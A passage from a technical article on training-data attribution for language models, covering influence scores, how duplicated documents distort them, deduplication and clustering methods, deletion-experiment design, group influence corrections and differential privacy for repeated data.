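All of these deletion experiments required training new models. Gradient-based attribution methods instead use an existing model to score every training document for a given target, and people often read the scores as estimates of leave-one-out effects. When a text is duplicated, each copy's score shrinks as the model learns the text, and all the copies get about the same score.

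### The influence-function score

Suppose a developer wants to know which pages taught the model to complete "The Maren Holt ran aground off" with "Esbjerg". Call this prompt and its answer the query, q, and a training page the document, d. An influence function gives the page this score:

> score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here ∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on the page, and ∇L(q) is the gradient on the query. If we ignore H, the score is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, because a training step on the page then also lowers the loss on the query.

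H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse lowers a page's score when changing the relevant weights would sharply raise the loss over the whole training set.

In the ridge regression with λ = 1, the size of the document gradient equals the model's remaining error, and the Hessian is m + 1, where m is the number of copies. Going from one copy to ten makes the gradient 5.5 times smaller and the Hessian 5.5 times larger, so the score falls from 0.25 to 0.0083.

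Language models have too many weights to compute the inverse Hessian exactly, so methods approximate it or leave it out. Grad-Dot takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient. TracIn does this at several checkpoints saved during training and adds up the results. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) describe TracIn as a form of credit assignment that estimates how much the loss on the query changed when the model trained on an example. TracIn can therefore credit an example for something the model would have learned from other copies anyway.

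### Why gradients shrink on well-learned text

Language models usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The log-odds of that token are log(p/(1 − p)). A small change dp in the probability changes the cross-entropy by −dp/p and the negative log-odds by −dp/(p(1 − p)). Therefore:

> cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × negative log-odds gradient

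| Probability of the correct token | Factor 1 − p | Compared with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1/50 |

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that the log-odds gradient doesn't vanish as p rises, at least when measured at the model's output. Its length there stays between 1 and about 1.4. The factor 1 − p drives the cross-entropy gradient towards zero.

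If forty newspapers print the same sentence, the model learns to predict it confidently, and the gradient for each copy shrinks. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this the low-loss penalty, a term from Hammoudeh and Lowd, and warns that it can hide highly influential groups of training examples.

For a page with thirty-nine copies, a tiny score is correct, because removing one copy changes almost nothing. But we can't tell from a small gradient why the model predicts the text so well. Suppose only one document mentions the Maren Holt and the ridge penalty λ is 0.01. The model fits the document almost perfectly, with w at 0.990, and the document's influence score is 0.0098. That is close to the 0.0083 for one of ten copies with λ = 1. But deleting the only document lowers w by 0.990, while deleting one of the ten copies lowers it by 0.009. The difference comes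 from the denominator 1 − h, which influence functions omit.

One remedy is to scale every gradient to the same length, as in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022). This removes the penalty but discards information, since the size of a gradient affects how much a training step changes the model.

### Ranked lists full of copies

Two identical pages have identical gradients, so gradient-based attribution methods give them identical scores. Paraphrases should at least score similarly. *Select or Project?* (2026) tests attribution methods on whether, given a paraphrase, they rank the original above other related texts.

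The ten highest-scoring pages for "Esbjerg" may therefore be ten reprints of the same report. A page that taught the model something different, such as which Danish towns have ports, could rank forty-first and be missed. Scores that account for interactions within a group can reduce this crowding, but the methods here score each page separately. If the reprints' gradients shrink enough, all forty may instead rank below irrelevant pages that the model predicts badly.

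The order of near-copies within the list means little. *SCARV* (2026) reports that this order can change when researchers retrain the model with a different random seed. In a sentiment dataset with planted duplicates, rankings based on each example's loss had an average correlation of 0.60 between seeds. Taking the median score over five runs raised this to 0.84, while a method that also pooled scores within duplicate clusters reached 0.80. TracIn-style rankings were more stable, with a correlation of 0.96 before any scores were combined.

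### A benchmark with known sources

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to test whether attribution methods can find the documents that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. The main experiments used 50 facts, each stated in N documents.

One task teaches functions that always return the same value. For example, the made-up function f7 returns the made-up value v7 for every whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, each about 140 words long, in genres such as tutorials, cheat sheets and software tests. The query uses the phrase "The output of f7(67) is", which none of these documents contains. For this target, the N documents are semantic duplicates.

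A harder version of the task adds a one-line distractor for each document, such as "The output of g7(23) is v7". Each distractor matches the query's format and contains the right answer, but is about a different function.

Another task teaches rules for sorting objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. A suitcase might go to Birch if it has a red strap, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. The queries use different nouns, such as "valise", and new combinations of properties.

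The researchers compared gradient-based methods with BM25, a search method that doesn't use the model at all. BM25 ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Two of the gradient-based methods did much better than the rest on the basic function task:

- EK-FAC computes the influence-function score with an approximate Hessian, which it builds layer by layer from smaller matrices.
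- TRAK treats the model as a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, compress the gradients by random projection and apply a leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. They drop the formula's denominator, the counterpart of 1 − h, because it made little difference in their tests. The score keeps the factor 1 − p.

The measure is recall: the share of a fact's N source documents that appear among the N highest-ranked documents. A random ranking would score 0.02 on the basic function task. These are the results for that task:

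| Documents per fact (N) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, wider projection | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This task is easy for BM25 because the function's name is in the query and in every source document. BM25 also had perfect recall on the sorting task, where no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. With distractors, its recall fell only to 0.89 at N = 50, while TRAK's was almost zero at every N.

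Park and colleagues average TRAK scores over models trained on random subsets of the data, partly to handle duplicates better. Yu and colleagues computed each TRAK score from a single model, so their results don't show whether this averaging helps. It might not have helped much at N = 50, since a random half of the data would still contain about 25 documents for each fact.

### Evidence in a few tokens

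Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to dilution. A document's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, so its score is an average of its tokens' scores. In a document about f7, only a few of the roughly 250 tokens give the value v7. The model predicts those tokens confidently, so the factor 1 − p makes their scores tiny, and the other tokens determine most of the document's score.

They tried two changes. One replaces the cross-entropy gradient of the training document with the log-odds gradient, which removes the factor 1 − p. The other averages only the ten highest token scores in each document. The table gives recall averaged over the different values of N:

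| Task and method | Original score | Top ten tokens | Log-odds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules, Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

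Across six methods and all three settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

On the basic function task, log-odds alone is enough, even when the average still includes every token. The main problem there seems to be how cross-entropy weights each token. With log-odds, the answer token was 5 to 11 times as common among Grad-Dot's ten highest-scoring positions as in the whole document, compared with at most 1.3 times with cross-entropy.

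Averaging does much more harm when there are distractors, because distractors are only about 12 tokens long and have little other text to dilute their scores. Summing the log-odds token scores instead of averaging them raised Grad-Dot from 0.05 to 0.85 and EK-FAC from 0.18 to 0.99. TRAK had a further problem because its factor 1 − p was 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, which the models had learned poorly, but less than 0.01 for the true sources.

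TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), was the exception among the methods with token scores. With distractors, its recall reached only 0.13 after both changes. TrackStar scales each document's gradient to a fixed length, which Yu and colleagues suspect favours short documents.

*Under the Influence* found a similar bias in a model trained from scratch on Wikipedia. Of the ten sentences that K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, ranked highest for each fact, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," and only 19% mentioned both the subject and the answer. The researchers attribute the fragments to gradient scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a short text.

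### What the extra documents explain

Dilution lowered recall even without any copies, so the redundancy null can't fully explain the low recall. At N = 1, when each fact had only one document, EK-FAC missed 30% of the sources and Grad-Dot missed 99%. At N = 50, EK-FAC missed 55%, so the extra documents can explain at most 25 of those 55 points. Both changes together raised recall to 1.00 at every N on the same trained models, so the gradients still contained the evidence.

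Even those 25 points may not be due to redundancy, because other things changed as N grew. The researchers kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model made 200 passes over each document at N = 1 but only 4 at N = 50. Because the added documents replaced repetitions of the same text, the model still trained on each fact about 200 times, and extra training on the fact can't explain the decline. The number of documents to rank also grew from 50 to 2,500. Doubling the number of facts from 50 to 100 lowered EK-FAC's recall from 0.67 to 0.22, even though the number of documents per fact stayed at ten.

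Compression also partly explains TRAK's larger fall. The standard version compresses each gradient from about 130 million numbers to 4,000, and its recall fell by 81 points between N = 1 and N = 50. With 126,976 numbers, recall fell by 46 points. Removing the factor 1 − p from the standard version made almost no difference, and recall was still 0.07 at N = 50. But in a version of TRAK that compresses each layer separately, and so allows token scores, recall at N = 50 rose from 0.37 to 0.91 with both changes. Compression and dilution together therefore seem to explain most of TRAK's failure.

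Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that compression with a narrow projection can badly distort the exact ranking, although strongly influential examples remain distinguishable from weakly influential ones. Their main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which isn't the case here.

An earlier experiment also suggests that gradient scores can identify the sources of a fact even when there are many copies. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts, each of which had an average of 62 source examples. On average, 99.5% of the ten examples that TracIn ranked highest were true sources, compared with 52% for BM25. The task was easier because TracIn ranked only a selection of candidates. The loss also covered only the masked names the model had to fill in, so little other text could dilute the evidence.

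### Good rankings and small deletion effects

The benchmark measures retrieval, so a method can score well on it even when removing one of several redundant sources has no effect on the same model. EK-FAC with both changes ranks all 50 sources of a fact first, but deleting any one of them would probably leave the model's answer unchanged.

The log-odds change may even make the scores worse estimates of leave-one-out effects, because it removes the factor that shrinks when a text is already well learned. In the ridge model, that factor is the remaining error. Removing it raises the score of each of ten copies from 0.0083 to 1/11, or 0.091, which is ten times the true leave-one-out effect of 0.009. The ten scores then add up to 0.909, exactly the effect of deleting the whole cluster, while the original influence scores add up to far less. The match is exact only because every label in the example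 is 1, and it may not carry over to a language model. Still, it suggests that a score can become more useful for finding a group of sources while becoming less accurate about each one.

### Removing the highest-ranked documents

Yu and colleagues also tested whether retraining a model without the documents a method ranks highest changes the model. They used FTRACE-TREX, a fact-tracing dataset by Akyürek and colleagues with about 1.56 million training examples made from Wikipedia abstracts. Each example is a sentence with a name hidden for the model to fill in, and annotations list the facts the sentence states.

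The researchers fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, and picked 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. For each method, they removed the highest-ranked examples for these facts, up to a total of 11,522, or 0.7% of the data. They fine-tuned the original model again with eight random seeds. Control models fine-tuned on all the data answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average.

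| Examples removed | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share of annotated sources removed |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, original | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 46 | 28% |
| Grad-Dot, original | 7 | 8% |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds and top ten tokens | 23 | 18% |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% |
| All annotated sources | 9 | 100% |

Removing a well-chosen set of examples can have a large effect, even if removing any one of them alone would have almost none. The researchers didn't test single removals, so how much the two effects differ is unknown. EK-FAC reached 44 points without selecting tokens, so nearly all the improvement came from log-odds.

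Some of the damage extended beyond the 50 facts. Accuracy on other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces, fell by 12 points for TRAK with log-odds and 14 for EK-FAC with both changes. Accuracy on facts with other relations changed by at most 4 points. Some of the highest-ranked examples apparently taught the model how to answer a type of question.

More surprisingly, removing every annotated source lowered the score by only 9 points. These sources were the same 11,522 examples in total, about 230 per fact. The annotations miss indirect evidence. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, from which a model could infer that he was born in Hawaii. The model had also been pretrained on Wikipedia, and each retraining started from those pretrained weights, so removing a sentence from the fine-tuning data did not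 remove the effect of the copy seen in pretraining.

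## Forming duplicate clusters and measuring their effect

In that last experiment, the model had learned each fact only partly from the annotated sources. A developer measuring a cluster deletion effect risks the same mistake, because any copy missing from the cluster stays in the training data. The developer therefore starts by finding pairs of texts that might match, then checks them and joins the matching pairs into clusters.

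### Finding candidate pairs

A corpus of one million documents has about 500 billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. Several search methods avoid most of these comparisons, and each finds a different kind of duplicate.

The simplest way to form duplicate clusters is exact hashing. A hash function turns each document into a short number, called a hash, and identical documents always get the same one, so the developer groups the documents whose hashes match. This takes a single pass over the corpus, but a changed dateline or even an extra space produces a completely different hash.

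A suffix array finds passages that documents share even if the rest of the text differs. The method treats the corpus as one long string and sorts every position alphabetically by the text that starts there. Repeated passages end up next to each other, so the developer only has to compare neighbours and record matches that meet a minimum length. Lee and colleagues found the repeated 50-token strings in C4 this way. The match has to be exact. If one copy of a 90-token passage has a different word in the middle, two matches of about 45 tokens remain, and a 50-token minimum excludes both.

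MinHash handles small edits better because it compares documents by the short word sequences they contain. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. The agency's sentence about the Maren Holt and the edited version with the Danish dateline contain 15 and 14 distinct two-word sequences and share 10, so s is 10/19, or 0.53. The paraphrase about fourteen sailors shares only "Maren Holt" with the original, so its s is 0.03.

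To estimate s quickly, MinHash gives every word sequence an effectively random number and keeps only the smallest number in each document. Each sequence across two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the documents have the same minimum with probability s. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers.

Comparing all the signatures would still take 500 billion comparisons. Banding avoids this by splitting each signature into b bands of r numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band. They agree on a given band with probability s^r, so:

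> chance of becoming a candidate pair = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The table compares two ways of splitting the same 100 numbers:

| Similarity s | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.68 |

With 20 bands of 5, the search would pair the two versions of the agency's sentence 56% of the time. Their similarity is low for such a small edit because the text is short. In a 500-word article, a new dateline would hardly change the similarity.

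For a deletion experiment, 20 bands of 5 is the better choice. It produces more false pairs, but the developer can discard those later, while a pair the search misses is hard to recover.

Neither setting would find the paraphrase. To look for it, the developer can embed every document and search for each one's nearest neighbours. This can find rewrites and translations, but also pages that only cover the same topic.

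### Joining pairs into clusters

Next, the developer checks the candidates. For near-duplicates, they can compute the exact similarity or count the edits between the two texts. For semantic duplicates, a person or a language model has to judge whether one text could replace the other. That judgment depends on the target, since a page can repeat another page's birth date without repeating its wording.

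The usual way to form clusters is to treat each confirmed pair as a link and put all documents connected by a chain of links into one cluster. This makes up for some of the pairs the search missed. For example, if the search failed to pair a reprint with the agency's original, the reprint can still join the cluster through another newspaper's version.

But chains can also connect texts that have nothing in common. Consider three texts:

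- Text A reports that the Maren Holt ran aground.
- Text B is a shipping roundup that prints text A and text C in full.
- Text C reports a strike at the port of Hamburg.

If A and C are equally long, each has a similarity of about 0.5 to B and about 0 to the other. With a threshold of 0.5, all three texts end up in one cluster. Deleting that cluster to see whether the model can still name Esbjerg would also delete the information about the strike.

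A higher threshold keeps the two ends of a short chain similar. If the threshold is 0.8, the first and last of three linked texts must have a similarity of at least 0.6. The ends of a longer chain can still have nothing in common. Suppose a live news page always shows nine paragraphs, and every update adds one and drops the oldest. Consecutive versions share eight of their ten distinct paragraphs, for a similarity of 0.8, but the first and tenth versions share none. If a crawler saved all ten versions, they would form one cluster.

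The developer could instead require every member to be similar to one central text, or to every other member, but stricter rules tend to split real clusters. One newspaper may cut the agency's report in half and another may double its length, so that both versions match the original but not each other. A result that holds for only one threshold is weak evidence, so it makes sense to repeat the deletion with a narrow cluster and a broad one.

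Some documents belong to more than one cluster. A long magazine essay on safety at sea might quote two paragraphs of the agency's report and a page of a maritime treaty. The essay resembles neither source overall, so a search for similar documents would miss it. A suffix array would find both quotations and link the essay to the ship reports and to the many other pages that quote the treaty. Deleting the essay along with the ship reports would also remove everything else in it. Clustering passages instead of documents avoids this by deleting only the two paragraphs quoted from the agency's report, although the essay's own commentary may still mention Esbjerg.

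### The deletion design

Once the cluster is ready, the developer needs five training sets: the full corpus, the corpus with one copy removed, with all but one copy removed, with every copy removed, and with an equal amount of unrelated text removed instead. The developer trains several models on each set, using different random seeds, and compares the averages.

Deleting forty random pages of unrelated text could degrade the model more than deleting forty reprints, because the random pages all differ in content while the reprints mostly repeat one report. Another cluster of about forty reprints, on an event unrelated to the target, would be a closer match.

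The control also accounts for changes in the amount of training. *LoRIF* points out that a model that makes a fixed number of passes over its data gets fewer weight updates when the dataset shrinks. This hardly matters when removing forty pages, but it could when removing a cluster of 250,000.

| One copy deleted | Whole cluster deleted | Unrelated text deleted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
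| Near zero | Large | Near zero | Redundancy |
| Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Irrelevant text, or substitutes outside the cluster |
| Near zero | Large | Equally large | General effect of losing data |

In the second case, the developer can search for looser copies and try again, as the n-gram deletion study did with its broader filters.

The table omits the training set that keeps only one copy. If training on that set gives a target value close to that of the full corpus, one copy was nearly enough to produce it.

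### How many training runs

A near-zero estimate is informative only if the measurement is precise enough to detect a small effect. Suppose the loss on a ship passage has a standard deviation of 0.05 between training runs. Deleting the whole cluster raises the average loss by 0.1, and deleting one copy raises it by 0.001. For the estimated effect to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 2 runs per training set for the cluster and about 20,000 for the single copy, because the number of runs required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

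The developer doesn't have to measure the single-copy effect that precisely to show redundancy. With 50 runs per training set, the standard error is 0.01. A result close to zero would then rule out a single-copy effect much above 0.02, a fifth of the cluster deletion effect.

Measuring the effect of a single example can require averaging over many training runs, even when nobody has planted duplicates. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small neural network on a concrete-strength dataset. They used an attribution method to predict how the model's output would change if individual examples were removed, then retrained to check. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero with single runs, but approached 0.9 as they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining still works but is noisy.

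The retraining test in *LoRIF* reduced the noise by pairing its 2,550 runs. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained the language model GPT2-small once on all 1,024 sequences and 50 more times with one randomly chosen sequence left out. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and data order. The missing sequence's batch had seven sequences instead of eight, so the later batches stayed the same.

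Averaged over the seeds, the measured effects had a mean rank correlation of 0.40 with the scores from the paper's method and 0.36 with those from an earlier method, LoGRA. The researchers did not report how the correlation changed with the number of seeds, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

Larger deletions can be much easier to detect. In another test from the same paper, the researchers removed the 128 highest-scoring examples for each of ten target passages from a corpus of 232,585. With only three seeds, the model's average perplexity on those passages, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, rose by 0.87. Removing the 128 lowest-scoring examples lowered it by 0.07. This test and the earlier one used different amounts of data, so their seed counts are not directly comparable.

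### Including and excluding whole clusters

Fifty runs on each of five training sets is 250 runs for one cluster. Repeating this for a thousand clusters would take about 200,000 runs, even if every comparison used the same 50 models trained on the full corpus.

The random-subset method from the memorization studies takes less compute, because the developer can use every model to measure every cluster's effect. The only change is to draw clusters instead of individual texts, so each model's training data includes either all forty ship reports or none. The cluster's effect is the difference between the IN and OUT averages.

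This keeps the other copies out of the OUT models' training data if the cluster is complete. If the search missed five copies and each has an independent one-in-four chance of inclusion, 76% of the OUT models will have trained on at least one of them.

The same models can reveal clusters that substitute for each other. For example, the forty reprints might form one cluster and a dozen rewritten reports another, with little effect from removing either alone. If each cluster has a 50% chance of being included, about a quarter of the models will have trained on neither. If the target changes greatly in those models, that would suggest that the two clusters belong together.

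The developer could also choose at random whether to include zero, one or all of each cluster's copies. The same experiment would then measure the value of repetition. As with any random-subset design, though, each model would train on only part of the corpus.

### Why adding up influence scores fails

Even this design requires many training runs, which few developers can afford for a large model. Influence functions need only one trained model, and adding up the scores of a cluster's members gives an estimate of the cluster's effect, though the sum may be inaccurate.

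*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea mainly to reduce computation. It divides the training data into groups and calculates one gradient per group instead of one per example. In tests on tabular data, images and text, this made standard attribution methods up to 10–50 times faster but somewhat less accurate. The groups were still useful for finding mislabelled examples and deciding which data to discard.

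Retraining without each of k groups, rather than each of n examples, reduces the number of models to train from n + 1 to k + 1, before any repeats to average out noise. It also captures any overlap among a group's members. The faster influence-function version doesn't, because it scores a group by adding up its members' scores. That version also puts each example in exactly one group, which is awkward for the essay with two quotations.

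In the ridge example with ten copies, the sum of the copies' scores was eleven times too small, because each score is computed with the other nine copies still in the training data.

The error reverses when someone adds copies. For a model trained with no copies, the influence function predicts that each new one will raise the weight by 1, so ten should raise it by 10. They actually raise it by 0.909. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) says in one place that summed influences overestimate the effect of near-duplicates and in another that they underestimate it. Both statements are true, because the first applies to adding copies and the second to removing them.

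### Correcting for the deleted copies

A Newton step fixes this by recalculating the Hessian without the deleted texts:

> influence function: H⁻¹ × (sum of the deleted texts' gradients)
>
> Newton step: (H without the deleted texts)⁻¹ × (the same sum)

In the ridge example, the sum of the gradients is 10/11. The influence function divides it by 11, the curvature with all ten copies present. The Newton step divides it by 1, the curvature that remains once they are removed, and gets the exact change, about 0.909. The Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*).

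When the loss isn't quadratic, the Newton step is an approximation, though it can be a good one. In a logistic regression with one weight w, ten identical examples and a penalty of w²/2, deleting nine of the examples lowers the weight by 1.23. The Newton step predicts a drop of 1.29, and the influence function predicts 0.62.

Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that, for logistic regression on random data, when k random examples are deleted from the training set of a model with d weights, the gap between the two estimates is about √(k/d) + √(d/k) times the Newton step's own error, ignoring logarithmic terms. For 100 deletions and 10,000 weights, the factor is about ten. Their proof assumes far more examples than weights, and their random data contain no copies, so the result is only a rough guide to duplicate clusters in language models.

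The main obstacle to using Newton steps is computation time, because each deleted group requires a new inverse Hessian, whereas influence functions can use the same one for every group. That might be acceptable for a single known cluster in a small model, but it would be very slow for thousands of clusters.

### Correcting for the target

Heo and colleagues correct a different error. Even if the estimated change in the weights is right, the target may not change in proportion to it. For example, a loss often rises slowly at first and then faster as the weights move away from their best values. Their method therefore adds a term for the curvature of the target. This term includes an interaction for every pair of examples in the group, which is positive when both shift the model in ways that affect the target similarly.

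The ridge example shows how the two corrections differ. Let the target be the model's squared error on the ship report, (1 − w)², and delete all ten copies:

| Method | Estimated rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | 0.015 |
| Sum with the interaction term | 0.022 |
| Newton step without the interaction term | 0.165 |
| Newton step with the interaction term | 0.992 |
| Retraining | 0.992 |

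The interaction term alone helps very little here because it still relies on the influence function's estimate of how far the weight moves. Together, the two corrections give the exact answer.

Heo and colleagues nevertheless found that their term helped considerably. They tested six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. For each, they built 50 groups of similar examples, usually 400 per group, and retrained the model with one group removed at a time. Their estimates had the highest rank correlation with the measured effects in all six cases, exceeding the plain sum's correlation by up to 0.67. The plain sum did well on handwritten digits but had a correlation close to zero in the hardest cases.

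These results may not carry over to duplicate clusters. Heo and colleagues grouped examples for which the model gave similar outputs, so a group could contain two quite different pictures of a 7. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, and their size is the main problem in the ridge example.

The interaction term also helped when they chose data to add. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on 13,534 examples selected from a pool of about 270,000. The model's average score across seven tests was 57.3 when they picked the examples with the highest individual influence, 63.0 when they picked at random, and 66.9 when they used the interaction term. Examples with high individual influence tend to resemble one another, so picking them while ignoring overlap can be worse than picking at random.

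In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) correct the estimated change in the weights with less computation than a full Newton step. They keep the direction that the influence function predicts and use the curvature of the deleted examples to calculate how far the weights should move. They can also split the deleted group into clusters and adjust each cluster's contribution separately.

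Using two clusters instead of one raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945 for a classifier of dogs and fish, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a larger image network. R² here measures how well the estimates match the reference values in size. Those values came from a related optimization problem that penalizes the model for moving far from its original outputs and weights, not from retraining. The groups were random samples, but splitting a group of exact copies would not improve the estimates, because all of its members have the same gradient.

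### Scoring a set by the information it provides

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a whole set by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without it. They replace the neural network with a simpler statistical model, a Gaussian process, for which they can calculate this uncertainty directly. For one prediction, the score is:

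> information loss = ½ ln(variance without the set / variance with the set)

Suppose ten identical reports each provide one noisy measurement of the same quantity, and both the noise and the initial uncertainty have a variance of 1. With all ten reports, the remaining variance is 1/11. Removing one raises it to 1/10, an information loss of 0.048. Removing all ten raises it to 1, a loss of 1.20, which is 25 times the loss from removing one. Scoring the ten reports as a group therefore accounts for overlap that adding their individual losses would miss.

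Information loss takes a lot of computation because it depends on all the remaining training data. Tailor and colleagues therefore also use information gain, which measures how much a set would reduce the uncertainty if it were the only training data. They build the set one example at a time. In the example above, the first report adds 0.35 and the tenth adds 0.048, so a page with different information can rank above the remaining copies.

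The method's discount for copies depends on the assumed noise. With a noise variance of 1,000 instead of 1, the tenth report adds 99% as much as the first. Tailor and colleagues prove that information gain approximates information loss when the noise is very large, but in that limit both scores become sums over the individual examples, so the discount disappears.

The score also has no sign. It measures how much a set narrows the range of likely predictions, but not whether it makes the correct answer more or less likely. Tailor and colleagues report competitive results on several tasks, including one that tests how predictions change after removing the highest-scoring sets.

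Planted copies would test all these estimates more directly. Wei and colleagues have already trained language models on passages that they inserted between 0 and 256 times. If a model trained on 256 copies of a passage, a good estimate of the effect of deleting the whole cluster should predict a loss on that passage close to the average for similar passages they never inserted.

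## When a duplicate cluster is the better unit and when it is not

Even a perfect estimate of a cluster's effect is the wrong number for some purposes. Suppose four people ask the developer about the forty pages on the Maren Holt. A journalist asks where the model got "Esbjerg". A lawyer asks whether the model would still name the town if the report had never been in the training data. An editor asks what would change if their newspaper withdrew its page. An engineer preparing the next corpus asks how many of the pages to keep.

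The ridge model with λ = 1 and forty copies gives very different answers:

| Question | Deletion to measure | Drop in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Would the model still say this without the content? | All forty | 0.976 |
| What changes if this page goes? | One | 0.0006 |
| What do the extra copies add? | All but one | 0.476 |

The lawyer needs the first row. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on attribution for image generators, defines a group's influence this way, comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained without the group.

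The journalist also needs to know about the cluster, but the effect of deleting it may not be enough. If a dozen reporters wrote their own stories about the accident, deleting the forty reprints might change nothing, even though the model learned from them. A list of every cluster that names the town would be more useful to the journalist than a list of single pages, which would mostly repeat the same report. The list would also give the effect of deleting each cluster and of deleting them all together.

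For the editor, who wants to know what withdrawing one page would change, the near-zero effect is the correct answer. A cluster score of 0.976 would wrongly suggest that withdrawing the page matters a great deal. Ley and colleagues argue that single-example attribution may be ill-defined, because removing one example out of billions is unlikely to change a model by a statistically significant amount. "Ill-defined" seems too strong, since the effect is well defined but tiny.

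### How many copies to keep

The engineer can use the cluster deletion effect to help decide whether the report belongs in the corpus at all. To decide how many copies to keep, the engineer needs to know what each further copy adds, which is 0.167 for the second and 0.0006 for the fortieth. Applying the cluster's value to every page would justify keeping all forty, and using the single-page value would justify deleting them all.

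The same mistake can hide bad data. If all forty pages named the wrong town, deleting any one of them would leave the model just as wrong, so testing pages one at a time would miss a problem that deleting the whole cluster would reveal.

Copies that disagree need more care. Heo and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, two similar examples with the same label tend to have diminishing returns, while two with different labels can help the classifier more than their separate effects suggest. Suppose thirty-nine pages name the wrong town and the fortieth corrects it. That page is a near-duplicate by its wording, but it isn't redundant, and a program that keeps one page at random would discard it 39 times out of 40.

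### Differential privacy for groups of copies

The choice of unit can also determine what a mathematical guarantee means. Differential privacy, for example, limits the effect of any one training example as follows:

> Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training algorithm, including its randomness, and D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one example. S is any set of outcomes, such as all the models that complete a particular phone number. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

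If forty pages contain the phone number, the datasets with and without it differ by forty examples. To get from one to the other, we can delete one page at a time and apply the inequality at each step. With δ = 0, each step multiplies the limit by e^ε, so m copies multiply it by e^(mε), and a guarantee of ε for one example weakens to mε for m copies.

Suppose a model trained without any of the pages would output the number with a probability of one in a million. The table gives the highest probability that differential privacy allows once the pages are in the training data:

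| Pages with the number | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 in a million | 1.6 in a million |
| 10 | 2.7 in a million | 148 in a million |
| 40 | 55 in a million | No limit |

In the last cell, the formula gives a number above 1, which rules nothing out. The allowance δ also grows, and for forty copies at ε = 0.1 it is about 510 times its original size.

These are upper limits, so a model may leak much less. But Kandpal and colleagues conclude that developers need to deduplicate even under a strong guarantee.

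A developer could instead train with a stricter ε. Guaranteeing an ε of 0.1 for any group of forty would require an ε of 0.0025 for a single example. That would require far more noise in training, and the developer would still need to know that no cluster has more than forty members.

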